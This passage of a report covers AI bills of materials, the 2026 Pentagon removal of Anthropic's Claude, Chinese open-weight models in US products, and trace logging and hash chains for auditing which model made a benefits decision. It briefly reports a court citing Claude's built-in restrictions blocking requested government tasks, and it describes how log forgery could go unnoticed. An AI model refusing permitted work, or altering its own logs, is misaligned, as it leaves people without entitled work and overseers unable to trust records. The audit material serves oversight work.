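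The next version of SPDX may make these omissions less common. The talk *What's new in SPDX 3.1* (Bennet, 2026) includes AI among the profiles under revision, and its abstract names AI agents, prompts and retrieval as additions. Bennet co-chairs the group that maintains the AI profile. A dedicated entry for prompts would make it easier to ask for them in a contract, although authors could presumably still leave it empty.

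Agents need further entries. *Execution-bound advisory automation for agentic AI* (2026) argues that security work based on ordinary SBOMs doesn't adequately capture chains of tool calls or communication between agents. *AgentRiskBOM* (2026) proposes a companion document that lists an agent's permissions. If the benefits integrator added an agent that could look up a claimant's earnings, the sample list might gain a model and a database, but the office would also want to know whether the agent could change the earnings record or only read it. Investigators of a particular claim would still need to know what the agent actually did, which a list of permissions doesn't show.

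An AI SBOM can also go out of date within two weeks of its author signing it. CISA links new SBOMs to new builds and releases of the software. The small model's alias moved to a different snapshot at the end of June 15, but the integrator made no new build and may not have noticed the change. From June 16, its AI SBOM listed a snapshot that was no longer in use, and anyone who relied on it would have misidentified the model behind 350 claims.

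Suppose the integrator noticed on June 20 and issued a corrected list. The new document's timestamp would show when the integrator edited it, so claims from the preceding four days could still be attributed to the wrong snapshot. The correction could also mislead someone investigating the June 9 denial. Ecma International's *CycloneDX Bill of Materials Standard* recommends that software use the newest version of a BOM when several share a serial number. This is sensible for checking today's system for vulnerabilities, but an investigator of an old decision needs the version that was accurate on the day, so the office has to keep every version, with the dates to which it applied.

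Pinning would prevent this error. Without it, the integrator would have to keep checking whether the alias pointed to a new snapshot. For an alias like OpenAI's chat-latest, whose snapshots the company doesn't name, even a diligent author could record only the alias and the date of each change.

### How complete AI SBOMs are

The largest measurement covers models that anyone can download. Erfan, Ryan and Rahman (2026), in *A Large-Scale Measurement of AI Bill of Materials Completeness in Hugging Face*, selected the 97,940 models with more than 100 downloads from 2.9 million entries on Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. They ran an OWASP tool that reads a model's public page, produces a CycloneDX file, and scores the file out of 100. The tool calculates the score by multiplying the share of fields present in each category by the points available for that category and adding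 the results. It deducts a percentage if too many important fields are missing.

| Category | Points available | Average coverage | Average points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Required format fields | 20 | 100% | 20.0 |
| Metadata | 20 | 40% | 8.0 |
| Basic identification and license | 20 | 82% | 16.4 |
| Model card | 30 | 20% | 5.9 |
| External references | 10 | 68% | 6.8 |

These points add up to about 57, and the deductions bring the average score to 54.3. The best score was 68.7, which 269 models shared. The average is somewhat inflated because a fifth of the points are for fields that the tool fills in itself, such as the name of the file format.

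Every file had the basic identification fields of model name, version and package identifier. But the study measured only whether a field was present, not whether its content was useful. Almost every file had a description, but only 211 of the 97,940 descriptions contained more than placeholder text. The field-by-field results don't cover weight hashes or parent models, so they don't show how often an auditor could confirm a model's snapshot or trace its lineage.

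Other fields were much rarer. About 39% of the files listed a dataset, 17% technical limitations and 10% a safety assessment, and none listed intended use. Many model cards on Hugging Face do discuss intended use, so the zero probably reflects the tool's limits as well as publishers' omissions. Erfan and colleagues generated all the files themselves, so their results measure how much an automatic tool can recover from public pages. A publisher who wrote an AI SBOM by hand could do better.

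A bill of materials probably reveals less about the origins and training data of closed models. *Driving AI Transparency* (Friedman and Leiserson, 2026), a memo from the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, notes that many of the largest commercial developers treat training data and lineage as trade secrets. The suppliers with the most customers would therefore often leave these entries blank.

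There is less evidence on adoption. *The State of SBOM Tools* (2025) examined 456 code repositories for SPDX tools and found only five that advertised support for version 3.0, the first version with an AI profile. Some of the others may have supported it without advertising it, and the study didn't measure use inside companies. Friedman and Leiserson report that several companies sell AIBOM services and that more than one major contractor claims to keep AIBOMs internally, but they describe practical use as at an early stage.

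### The case for AI SBOMs

Friedman led work on SBOMs at two US agencies, including CISA, and he and Leiserson advocate extending them to AI. They argue that when someone discovers a fault in a model or dataset, an organization with good component lists can quickly find the systems that contain it. They also expect suppliers to have more reason to choose good components if customers can see where those components come from.

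The benefits case supports the argument about speed. Suppose another agency found that open-document-reader 1.0 sometimes drops the first syllable of "unable". The benefits office could search its AI SBOM, see that its extraction model descends from that model, and test it for the same fault. It might then find the cause of the bad denial without learning which model wrote the draft. Without the lineage entry, the office would have no particular reason to connect the two models.

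An AI SBOM is also fairly easy to enforce. A customer can check whether the document exists and follows the format, and Friedman and Leiserson argue that a component missing from the list could be a breach of contract on its face. The list would make run-time logs more useful too. If the gateway's log recorded a model that wasn't on the integrator's list, the office would know that someone had changed the system without telling it.

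They argue that the G7 document can't serve as a minimum because its elements are optional, and that some of its categories, such as security controls, are too open-ended for different organizations to fill in consistently. They also object that it was developed without broad participation from industry and other users. Their own starting list has 21 fields, 12 for datasets and 9 for models. It records the organization that created a model (its origin) separately from the one that provided it (its supplier). For Grok on USAi, xAI would be the origin and a cloud company could be the supplier.

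The 21 fields don't include prompts or routing rules. Friedman and Leiserson want every AIBOM to come with a full SBOM, which would list the router's software but not necessarily its settings. They also concede that an AIBOM can't fully capture a system's state or behavior at a particular moment, and the benefits office needs that information for June 9.

They don't recommend making AIBOMs compulsory at once. If each agency asked for different fields, suppliers would have to prepare several versions of the same information and might oppose AIBOMs altogether. As a first step, agencies could require contractors to keep an internal inventory of software, models, datasets, tools and services, detailed enough to assess new risks quickly. They acknowledge that customers wouldn't see this inventory and would have to trust the contractor's statements about it. Their sample legislation gives officials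 540 days to agree on the fields and another 180 to add AIBOMs to procurement rules, so a full requirement could take almost two years from enactment.

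## Can an agency find one company's model when ordered to remove it?

In 2026 the Pentagon ordered its own offices and its contractors to remove every product of Anthropic, the company that develops the Claude models. The order tested the kind of internal inventory that Friedman and Leiserson recommend, because nobody can remove a model without knowing which systems use it. Contractors had to search their own systems, report what they found and certify that they had removed it. The Pentagon had reportedly stopped using Claude by early October, about seven months after the order. There is no public count of uses the search missed.

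### The order and its deadlines

The dispute grew out of a July 2025 contract that barred using Claude for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon argued that the military must be able to use technology "for all lawful purposes", without a supplier restricting its operations. Anthropic said the government was illegally retaliating against it for insisting on two narrow limits.

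On February 25, before the ban, the Pentagon asked Boeing and Lockheed Martin to assess their reliance on Claude, and it planned to ask all its major weapons contractors, according to Axios' *Pentagon takes first step toward blacklisting Anthropic*. A Boeing spokesperson said the company's defense division had no active contracts with Anthropic, but the division could still have used Claude through another supplier's product. O'Brien and Toropin (2026) reported in *Pentagon officially defines Anthropic as ‘supply chain risk’* that Lockheed later expected "minimal impacts" because none of its work depended on a single supplier of language models. Lockheed could still have had Claude in many places without depending on it.

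On February 27 President Trump told all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's technology and gave them six months to phase it out. The Pentagon formally designated the company a supply chain risk in letters dated March 3. The removal deadline then moved twice, according to memos described in Breaking Defense's *Air Force pushing contractors to purge Anthropic by Sept. 1* (2026).

| Date | Source of the instruction | Deadline for removal |
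|---|---|---|
| February 27 | Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth | August 27 |
| March 6 | Kirsten Davies, the Pentagon's chief information officer | September 2 |
| April 2 | Davies, in a nearly identical second memo | September 29 |
| July 9 | Air Force Research Laboratory, to its contractors | September 1, with a report due August 1 |

The instructions took months to reach some contractors. Davies's March memo gave contracting officers 30 days to notify them. If the April memo kept that deadline, it fell on May 2. But the Air Force didn't issue its own order until May 21, and the laboratory's notice came 98 days into the 180 days Davies had allowed. The notice suggests that some contractors had heard earlier. Any contractor who first learned of the order from the notice had 23 days to find every use of Anthropic's products in its systems.

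### What contractors had to find and certify

Davies told officials to start with systems that support critical missions, such as nuclear weapons and missile defense. To do that, officials already needed to know which of those systems used Claude. Only Davies could grant exemptions, and only for critical work with no viable alternative, according to CBS News' *Internal Pentagon memo orders military commanders to remove Anthropic AI technology*. Offices requesting an exemption had to submit a plan for reducing the risk. Published accounts of the memos describe deadlines, exemptions and a web form for contractors' reports, but no technical test for detecting Claude in a product.

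Contractors' legal duties came partly from the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA), one of two laws the Pentagon invoked. Mayer Brown's *Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation Takes Effect* (2026), a law firm's guide for contractors, explains the standard contract clause that applies the act. A contractor affected by an exclusion order must make a "reasonable inquiry" into whether it gave the government a banned product or used one while performing the contract. It must report any such case within three business days and describe its corrective plans within ten. The clause also binds all subcontractors.

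The clause covers products used during the work, which matters for AI because a programmer might use Claude to write part of a radar system's software without putting any Anthropic component in the finished system. A bill of materials for the delivered software could be complete and still omit Claude, so the contractor would have to check its programmers' tools as well.

Contractors also had to work out which uses of Claude were barred. Hegseth's original announcement barred companies that worked with the military from "any commercial activity with Anthropic". The Pentagon later narrowed this to work on defense contracts, and Microsoft's lawyers concluded that the company could keep working with Anthropic on other projects. A company with military and civilian customers therefore needed to know which contract each use of Claude served. One company-wide subscription might cover both kinds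 of work, and a list of the company's software would not separate them.

The March memo required contractors to certify by the deadline that no prohibited use remained. *Pentagon opens door to exempt Anthropic use beyond 6-month ramp-down, memo says* (Alper, 2026) quoted Franklin Turner, a government contracts lawyer, who thought it "really hard for most vendors" to certify this for their whole supply chain. His example was open-source code that Anthropic had written. A program can contain such code without sending a request to Claude, so a search for connections to the model would miss it.

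A rough calculation supports Turner's view. Suppose a contractor relies on statements from 40 software suppliers, each with a 3% chance of overlooking a use of Claude. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all 40 statements are correct is 0.97 to the power of 40, or about 30%. A contractor who read every statement carefully and certified in good faith would still probably be wrong. These figures are invented, and many suppliers would have no Claude to overlook, but even small error rates add up across many suppliers.

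No contractor quoted in these accounts publicly named a product it had been unable to check. The closest thing to an official admission of difficulty came before the ban, when a senior defense official told Axios that Claude would be "an enormous pain in the ass to disentangle". Breaking Defense attributed the difficulty to subcontracts and partnerships between software companies, which can leave users unaware that an application relies on Anthropic.

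### Claude inside Palantir's software

The best-documented way Claude entered military systems was through Palantir, a data company that hosted it on secure military networks. Military staff used Claude there mainly to sort and summarize large amounts of intelligence. Palantir's Maven Smart System, a platform for analyzing intelligence, was one of the products that included Claude.

In February, Claude was the only language model publicly known to be running on the Pentagon's classified networks. An investigator examining a disputed summary from one of those networks could probably have identified the developer without any log, but not the specific model snapshot. Claude was presumably easy to find in Maven too, since Palantir had put it there.

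Replacing Claude took more work. A source close to Palantir told Scientific American that changing the model itself was simple. But according to the magazine's article *How exactly does the Pentagon evict Claude?*, staff would have to dismantle each integration separately, and any replacement needed security approval before it could run on a classified network. Lauren Kahn, a former Pentagon official, said that even installing Microsoft Office there "takes months and months and months".

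Kahn also worried that staff who had learned to spot Claude's typical mistakes would keep looking for them while the new model made different ones. Similarly, an office reviewing old intelligence summaries would need to know the day each system changed models to decide which kinds of error to look for.

On September 10 Emil Michael, the under secretary of defense for research and engineering, told reporters that about 90% of the work on classified systems had moved to other suppliers, and that the Palantir work had moved "months ago" (Vincent, 2026, *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October*). Michael considered the Pentagon's reliance on one model a mistake and wanted several in future. Maven's users had already tried newer versions of ChatGPT as well as Grok. Using several models makes the military less dependent on any one company, but the next order to remove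 a supplier would require staff to work out which of those models each system was using.

### How complete was the removal?

*El Pentágono deja de utilizar las herramientas de IA de Anthropic* (BBC News Mundo, 2026) reported on October 5 that the Pentagon had stopped using Anthropic's tools. That was six days after the final deadline, although the last systems may have switched earlier. *美 국방부·앤트로픽 갈등⋯'클로드' 퇴출* (정, 2026), a Korean account of the BBC's reporting, attributes the delay to Claude's presence in several systems. It puts the overrun at about two months past the original late-August target, but October 5 was only about five weeks after that target.

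Palantir's chief technology officer, Shyam Sankar, gave a similar account a week later. He said Claude had "already been replaced" at the Pentagon with no operational impact (Stan, 2026, *Palantir’s Shyam Sankar says the Pentagon has replaced Anthropic’s AI*). Sankar was well placed to know about Palantir's own products, which were known to include Claude, but his statement is weaker evidence about tools that subcontractors might have overlooked.

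Michael's 90% has a related weakness, because officials can calculate a percentage only from the uses they know about. If they listed 100 uses of Claude but missed another 10, then removed 90 of those listed, they would report 90% when the true figure was 82%. After removing the last ten on the list, they would report 100% while the ten unlisted uses were still running.

An agency can estimate how many uses of a model it has missed by searching in two separate ways, much as biologists estimate an animal population by catching animals twice. Suppose questionnaires find 80 products that use Claude, and network records find 50, of which 40 are also on the first list. The records found half of the products on the questionnaire list. If they also found half of all products that use Claude, the total is about 100. The two searches together found 90, so about 10 remain undiscovered.

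The estimate is too low if the same products tend to escape both searches. A tool that reaches Claude through another company's servers could escape both, because its supplier might not mention Claude and the agency's network records would show only a connection to that supplier. There is no public sign that the Pentagon made such an estimate.

Blocking the model is a more direct test. If the benefits office had to remove the developer of its fallback model, the integrator could block that model at the gateway and see which requests failed. In June the fallback handled only 20 of the office's 1,000 claims. A block would have affected all 20, while a random check of 100 claims would have had about a 12% chance of including none of them. But a block would interrupt those claims unless another model could take over, and it wouldn't detect an agent that contacted the supplier without going through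 the gateway. Deliberately causing failures to find a dependency could be dangerous on a system that supports combat operations.

### The court rulings and the position in December 2026

Two courts reached different results under different laws. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for Anthropic. *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'* (Kelley, 2026) reports that she found "unlawful retaliation". Her order blocked the measures challenged in that case, including the instruction that federal agencies cut ties with the company, but left the Pentagon free to stop using Claude, according to *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026).

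On September 25, the federal appeals court for the D.C. Circuit upheld the Pentagon's separate exclusion of Claude under FASCSA by two votes to one (*Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*, 2026). The majority found ample support for treating Claude's integration into military systems "by the Department or its contractors" as a security risk, partly because restrictions built into Claude had stopped it from performing some tasks that government users requested.

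Anthropic asked for a rehearing on October 13. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, written on November 20 while the request was pending, Morse (2026) expected the full court to grant it. As far as public reports show, the exclusion still applied to Pentagon contracts in early December.

For civilian agencies, however, Anthropic in September extended its $1-per-user offer through October 31, according to Will (2026) in *Anthropic extends its GSA OneGov deal for Claude by one month*. USAi also offers Anthropic's models. A contractor that serves both kinds of agency might therefore need to keep Claude out of one project while supplying it for another.

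Agencies have reasons to keep their inventories even after they finish the removal. If Anthropic wins, they may need to know where Claude used to run. They may also have to investigate a decision that Claude influenced before the removal, and replaying that decision would require access to a model the Pentagon has excluded from its systems.

### Chinese open-weight models in American products

Claude's weights aren't public, so a product that uses it normally depends on access from Anthropic or a partner such as Palantir. Those companies have customer records that could help trace where Claude is used. With an open-weight model, anyone can download the weights, change them and run the result under a new name, without dealing with the developer again.

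This worried the Republican chairs of the House Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party. Their joint report, *Beijing's AI Playbook*, published on November 20, 2026, found that American companies already use Chinese open-weight models widely, but that much of this use is "hard to track" (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). The chairs argue that tracing modified copies is much harder than finding a piece of equipment, because a copy can pass into other products without any disclosure of its origin.

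The committees also gathered their evidence largely by asking companies for it. In April they wrote to Airbnb and Anysphere, which makes the coding tool Cursor, asking for details of the Chinese models they used and why they chose them, according to Nextgov's *House panels probe Airbnb, Anysphere over use of Chinese AI models* (2026). They later examined DoorDash too, and reviewed company documents as well as the written answers. The report calls the three companies "illustrative, not exhaustive", so their answers can't show how common it is for companies to use Chinese models. In the parts of the report reviewed for Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026), the committees didn't accuse any of the three of breaking the law.

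The answers do suggest how much a company can find when it looks. IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) gives the main figures:

- Airbnb runs customized versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States. One helps power an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarizes about 250,000 support cases and calls.
- DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families that each cost at least $5,000 to run. It estimated that replacing one model embedded in a larger system could take six months.

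DoorDash's figure could omit cheaper uses because of the $5,000 threshold. It also counts model families, and each family may include several models and many snapshots.

Airbnb and DoorDash both used Chinese AI models without paying a Chinese developer, so searching their payments for the names of Chinese AI companies would have found nothing. Their computing bills would show the cost of the servers, but not necessarily which models ran on them.

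A new name can hide a model's origin, as with Composer 2, a coding model from Anysphere, the maker of Cursor. According to the House Homeland Security Committee's *Chairmen Garbarino, Moolenaar Announce Joint Investigation into National Security Risks* (2026), Anysphere "reportedly" built it on an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, a Chinese company. The committees apparently learned about the base model from public reports and then questioned Anysphere. A federal contractor that searched its software inventory for "Moonshot" would have found Composer 2 only if someone had recorded the base model.

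According to *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026), the report's 12 recommendations include an AI bill of materials and a ban on Chinese models in federal contract work. To enforce the ban, officials would have to decide whether it covers an American company's model that began as a Chinese one, and how much further training, if any, would exempt it.

The benefits office could comply with part of such a ban using its existing list, which names the extraction model's parent. But the list gives the parents of the small, large and fallback models as "Unknown". For those three, the office would have to send the integrator a questionnaire, and the integrator would have to ask the suppliers.

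## What must be logged to reconstruct which model did what?

An inventory narrows the possible models behind the June 9 denial to three. A trace, the linked log records of every step taken for one request, can show which of them wrote the draft. Its usefulness depends on the fields each program records, and the agency, the integrator and the supplier each hold a different part of the trace.

### How a trace follows a request

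The first program to handle a request assigns it a trace ID, a long random string. Every later program copies that ID into its records and passes it on with the request. Engineers call the record of one step a span. Each span has its own ID, a start and end time, and the ID of its parent, the step that started it. Software can use the parent IDs to arrange the spans into a tree, even if they arrive from several machines out of order.

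*vLLM Semantic Router* (2026), a paper on an open-source router, describes a tree of this kind. A root span covers the whole request, a "decision span" records which routing decision matched and with what confidence, and an "upstream span" covers the call to the chosen model. The router sends the trace ID to the model server in the standard W3C Trace Context format, so the server's spans can join the same tree.

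Software records a step as a span only if someone has set it up to do so. A gateway can record only the traffic that passes through it, as Wang (2026) notes in *OpenTelemetry GenAI Conventions*, a post on the blog of a company that sells a gateway. Document searches inside an application and calls that bypass the gateway need their own logging.

### The model requested and the model that answered

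Records from different companies are easier to combine if they use the same field names. OpenTelemetry, an open-source project, publishes standard names for telemetry, including a set for generative AI. Its *Gen AI* has one field for the model requested, with the example gpt-4, and another for the model that answered, with the example gpt-4-0613. A difference between the two can reveal an alias, a router's choice or a fallback. *From Benchmarks to Behaviors* (2026) presents an agent-auditing framework that stores both names because the requested name may not correspond to a stable model.

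OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* requires every model call to have an operation name and a provider name, as well as the requested model if available, but the answering model is only "Recommended". This last field must contain the exact name of the model used, yet logging software can usually only copy what the supplier returns. If the supplier returns a deployment name, as Azure's Responses API did for Zairi, the field will contain that instead of the model's name. The provider name can be wrong too. Many companies offer models through an interface that imitates OpenAI's, so software may log "openai" for a model that someone else runs.

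The standard is also unfinished. OpenTelemetry moved the AI fields to a separate repository in June 2026 and still labels them "Development". Wang found no official release there as of August 21 and advises users to check which fields their software produces.

The published list has no fields for the models a router considered, its score, its cost setting, the reason for a fallback, or whether the requested name was an alias, though developers can add their own. A fallback run by the gateway is still partly visible because the failed attempt gets its own span with an error code. If the supplier switches models on its side, the gateway handles only one call, so its log can show the switch only through the answering-model field.

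*Model Routing as a Trust Problem* (Schmalbach, 2026) proposes filling this gap with a "route receipt", a short record that accompanies each answer. The receipt can include the requested and resolved models, and it states whether the name was a moving alias and whether a fallback occurred. It also records when an event did not happen, so readers can distinguish "no fallback" from a missing entry. In April 2026, Schmalbach checked the documentation of eight platforms and serving programs and found parts of such a receipt, but no complete one. The survey lists no per-answer route record for Microsoft's service. Six months later, *Sensitive-Topic Leakage Through LLM Routing Metadata* (Chen, 2026) counted Microsoft's among five routing products that return or record the chosen model in a named field. These findings are compatible because the model's name is only one part of a route.

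### The trace of the disputed claim

Here is a trace for the June 9 denial, with invented values. All seven spans share the trace ID 4bf9...

| Span | Parent | Start | Step | Main values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | None | 10:41:06 | Gateway receives the claim | Claim D-2207, forty pages |
| 2 | 1 | 10:41:07 | Extraction | claims-extraction 2.1; output contains "able to stand" |
| 3 | 1 | 10:41:58 | Routing | Router 5; score 0.05, threshold 0.07; chose "small" |
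| 4 | 1 | 10:41:59 | Drafting begins | Eligibility instructions, revision 14 |
| 5 | 4 | 10:41:59 | Retrieval | Two pages of the benefits manual, with hashes |
| 6 | 4 | 10:42:00 | Model call | Requested small-latest; answered small-2026-03-03 |
| 7 | 1 | 10:42:09 | Filter | Filter 1.4; no problem found |

The log entry for the model call in span 6 would look roughly like this. OpenTelemetry defines the names that begin with "gen_ai", and the integrator defined the two that begin with "benefits".

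```json
{
  "trace_id": "4bf9...",
  "span_id": "6",
  "parent_span_id": "4",
  "gen_ai.operation.name": "chat",
  "gen_ai.provider.name": "cloud-company-a",
  "gen_ai.request.model": "small-latest",
  "gen_ai.response.model": "small-2026-03-03",
  "gen_ai.response.id": "resp-8841",
  "gen_ai.request.temperature": 0.2,
  "gen_ai.request.max_tokens": 800,
  "benefits.prompt.revision": 14,
  "benefits.output.sha256": "c3a9..."
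}
```

The caseworker signed the letter at 11:26, long after the software had finished. The office's case system therefore stores the signature separately, with the trace ID and a hash of the letter. If that hash matches the draft's hash, the caseworker signed the model's text without changing it.

With this trace, the office can tell that the small model wrote the draft, instead of estimating a 70% chance that it did. It can also see why the router chose that model. The claim's score of 0.05 would have sent it to the large model before someone changed the cost setting and doubled the threshold to 0.07. The office can also find the missing "un" by comparing the text in span 2 with the scan.

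### Deleting one field at a time

The value of each field becomes clearer if it is the only one missing.

| Missing field | Question that the trace no longer answers | Possible substitute |
|---|---|---|
| Trace ID | Which records belong to this claim? | Matching times, if few claims run at once |
| Parent ID | Which step used the manual pages? | A guess from the times |
| Requested model | Did the office get the model it asked for? | The gateway's saved settings for that day |
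| Answering model | Which snapshot wrote the draft? | The alias's history, if the supplier publishes it |
| Router's score and threshold | Did the claim look easy, or had someone changed the cost setting? | Rerunning the same router with the same settings |
| Prompt revision | Which eligibility rules did the model receive? | Dated copies of the instructions |
| Extracted text | Did the error happen before the draft or in it? | Running the extraction model on the scans again |
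| Hashes of manual pages | Which wording of the manual did the model receive? | An archive of the manual |
| Temperature | Which settings should a replay use? | The application's saved settings |
| Response ID | Which of the supplier's records covers this call? | Time and token count |
| Start time | Which alias target and filter rules applied? | The times of neighboring spans |
| Span 7 | Did the filter check the draft at all? | The filter's own log, if it has one |

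Most substitutes for a missing log field depend on another field. If the answering model is missing, the office can work out the snapshot from the alias and the date, because small-latest pointed to the March 3 snapshot through June 15. If the date is also missing, two snapshots remain possible. The substitute also fails if the supplier switched to a fallback without reporting it.

Rerunning the extraction model is a weak substitute for logging its original output, because the second run may read the word correctly. The office would then have a correct transcript and a wrong denial, and might blame the small model for the extraction model's error.

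### Who approved the change?

The trace contains the threshold but not the name of the person who changed it. Ojewale, Suresh and Venkatasubramanian (2026), in *Audit Trails for Accountability in Large Language Models*, propose a longer record that combines technical events with human decisions. It covers a model's whole life:

| Stage | What the audit trail records | Example for the benefits office |
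|---|---|---|
| Pretraining | Data sources, training runs, release decisions | The supplier's release of the March 3 snapshot |
| Choosing a base model | Exact version, license, intended use, owner | Why the integrator chose the small model |
| Adaptation and evaluation | Training data or prompts, test results, approval | Tests of instructions revision 14 |
| Deployment | What went live, when, with which settings | The router's new cost setting |
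| Monitoring | Usage, incidents, complaints, corrections | The claimant's complaint and the office's response |

The human decisions are approvals, waivers of normal controls, and attestations that something is true. Each has an owner, a reason and a scope. If the manager who raised the threshold had to file an approval, the office could see who had accepted a cheaper model for harder claims and why.

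The architecture has three layers. The capture layer uses small pieces of code to report events from training tools, deployment software and running services. The store layer adds each event to a log that nobody can alter unnoticed. The use layer lets auditors check the log, filter it by model or deployment, and export the relevant part.

Ojewale and colleagues built a Python prototype that plugs into Hugging Face's training software and into web services. People record their decisions through a command-line tool. For each request to a running model, the prototype stores hashes of the request and response, the time taken and, optionally, a short preview. The shared event format has a single field for the model, so a multi-model system would need to add the names of the model requested and the model that answered, along with a trace ID. The paper acknowledges that systems with several components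 need matching formats and a way to connect events, and warns that a sequence of events doesn't establish what caused an outcome.

The paper describes the overhead as modest but reports no measurements. Two later papers measured similar logs. In *AuditWeave* (2026), protected recording took 93 times as long as adding items to a plain list, but one processor core handled about 44,600 events a second, or one every 22 microseconds. *Agent Flight Recorder* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) reports a median delay of 48 microseconds and 512 bytes of storage per event. At those rates, eight records for each of the office's 1,000 claims in June would take up about 4 megabytes and less than half a second of computing, so neither delay nor storage is a good reason to leave the records out.

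### What agents add

An agent may make dozens of model calls and use several tools before it produces an answer. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (2026), a survey, therefore says that agent logs should include model calls, tool use and messages between agents.

*Auditable Agents* (2026) distinguishes a log's coverage, the share of relevant actions it records, from its fidelity, which depends on whether each entry has enough detail to reconstruct the action. A log needs both. Suppose the integrator adds an agent that looks up claimants' earnings. If the log records every lookup but omits the claimant's number and the figure returned, it has full coverage, but nobody could use it to check whether the agent read the wrong person's earnings.

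Bindschaedler and colleagues record eight kinds of information for each action: what the model proposed, which rules the software checked, who approved it, what ran, what changed, which documents and tool results the agent used, which code was installed, and which other agent requested the work. The eight do not include the name or version of the model that proposed the action, so an agency using this format for a multi-model agent would need to add that information.

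Randomness also makes replay harder. *AUDITA* (2026) records both the model's hash and the random seed, the number from which software generates its random choices. With both, an investigator is much more likely to reproduce an answer, even when the temperature is above zero. As with an AI SBOM, though, customers can't compute the hash of a hosted model.

Many agents don't protect their logs at all. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), most write to a simple file that a malicious tool could overwrite.

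### How a chain of hashes reveals tampering

A hash chain makes such changes visible. Each entry includes the hash of the entry before it, and its own hash covers both:

hash of entry n = H(contents of entry n + hash of entry n − 1)

H is a hash formula such as SHA-256. Here are three steps from the disputed claim, with invented hashes cut to four characters:

| Entry | Contents | Previous hash | Own hash |
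|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Router chose "small" | 0000 | a41c |
| 2 | small-2026-03-03 wrote the draft | a41c | 7be2 |
| 3 | Filter found no problem | 7be2 | d095 |

Suppose someone later changes entry 2 to name the large model. The new contents produce a different hash, say 19f3, which doesn't match the stored 7be2. If the forger also replaces the stored hash, it won't match the 7be2 that entry 3 records as its previous hash. Deleting entry 2 also breaks the chain, because entry 3's previous hash would no longer match the entry before it.

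A forger who controls the whole log can recalculate every hash from entry 2 onward, producing a consistent chain that ends in, say, 52c8 instead of d095. Only someone who had saved d095 elsewhere could detect the change. *aiAuthZ* (2026) states this limit and lets operators copy the latest hash to outside storage that nobody can overwrite. *A Black Box for Agentic Processes* (2026) likewise argues that a protected log under the operator's control still requires trust in the operator. It points to trusted timestamps, in which an outside service signs a statement that a hash existed at a certain time.

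Bindschaedler and colleagues put the hashes on a public blockchain, which cost $2.30 for 100,000 events. They consider this worthwhile mainly when the parties haven't agreed on a neutral record keeper in advance. The benefits office and its integrator already have a contract, so the integrator could instead send the office its latest hash every hour, on the hour. The integrator could still rewrite entries made since the last hash, so it would have had 18 minutes to alter the record of the 10:42 draft.

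Hashing cannot correct an entry that was false when it was logged. If a bug made the gateway record "small" when the large model had answered, the hash chain would preserve the error. The same would happen if the supplier reported the wrong model name, so proving that a reported name is true requires other methods.

A chain also can't reveal that an entry was never made. If a program called the fallback model without going through the gateway, entries 1 to 3 would still connect without a gap. Bindschaedler and colleagues state that completeness is not one of their goals. Zhao (2026) argues in *Auditable Claims about AI Agents* that a claim such as "every action is logged" must be checked against a second record that the agent doesn't write and that every relevant action has to reach.

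The benefits office could use the supplier's bill as a partial second record. If the bill lists 700 calls to the small model in June and the gateway's log has 697, at least three calls are missing from the log. The totals don't show which ones, and they would still match if the log omitted one call and included another that never happened. A bill with a response ID for each call would solve both problems.

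### Joining three organizations' records

No single organization has the whole history of the denial.

| Holder | Records | Identifiers |
|---|---|---|
| Benefits office | Signed letter, caseworker's edits, claim file | Claim number, trace ID |
| Integrator | Gateway trace, router score, prompts, extracted text | Trace ID, response ID |
| Cloud company A | Snapshot served, its own filters, the machine used | Response ID |

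An investigator would use the claim number to find the trace ID, then the trace ID to find the response ID. If the office's case system doesn't store the trace ID, the first lookup fails. A gateway that creates its own identifiers is safer than one that accepts them from users' programs. *Governing Enterprise AI Traffic at Scale* (2026) describes a working gateway that creates its own IDs to prevent forgery. This gateway logs both the requested and the standard model name for each request, but its metrics merge aliases into one standard name. That makes totals cleaner, but staff who kept only the metrics couldn't tell which requests had used an alias.

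Zhao's teaching example shows what happens without a shared identifier. A firm must prove that a person approved every email with an attachment that its agent sent outside the firm. For one email, the records from the agent, the approval server and the mail gateway match. For another, the agent's log lacks the identifier and the approval server has lost an hour of records. Zhao classifies that email as "undecidable" rather than as a violation.

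The first email also shows why clocks matter. The server recorded the approval at 10:02:11, and the agent logged the email at 10:02:14. If the server's clock was four seconds behind the agent's, the approval came after the email.

Investigators can sometimes measure such an error. In the benefits trace, the gateway sent its request to the small model at 10:42:00 and had the answer by 10:42:09. Suppose the cloud company's log shows the work starting at 10:41:57 and ending at 10:42:05. The work can't have started before the gateway sent the request, so the company's clock must be at least three seconds slow. It can't have ended after the gateway had the answer, so the clock is at most four seconds slow. The office could then correct the company's other times from that morning.

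Hashes can establish the order of log entries without clocks. In Bindschaedler and colleagues' system, when one agent gives work to another, the second agent's log includes the hash of the first agent's entry, so that entry must have been written first.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) makes whoever runs the layer that coordinates the agents responsible for keeping records coherent across organizations. In the benefits system, that would be the integrator, the only party in contact with all the others. But the integrator may also be at fault, which is a good reason for the office to keep its own copies of the hashes.

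Suppliers may refuse to hand over their logs. Ojewale and colleagues suggest a signed pointer instead, with a record's location and a few harmless facts such as the model version and a hash. If a dispute arises, the office can check that the record it receives is the one the supplier originally referred to.

### Privacy, secrecy and storage

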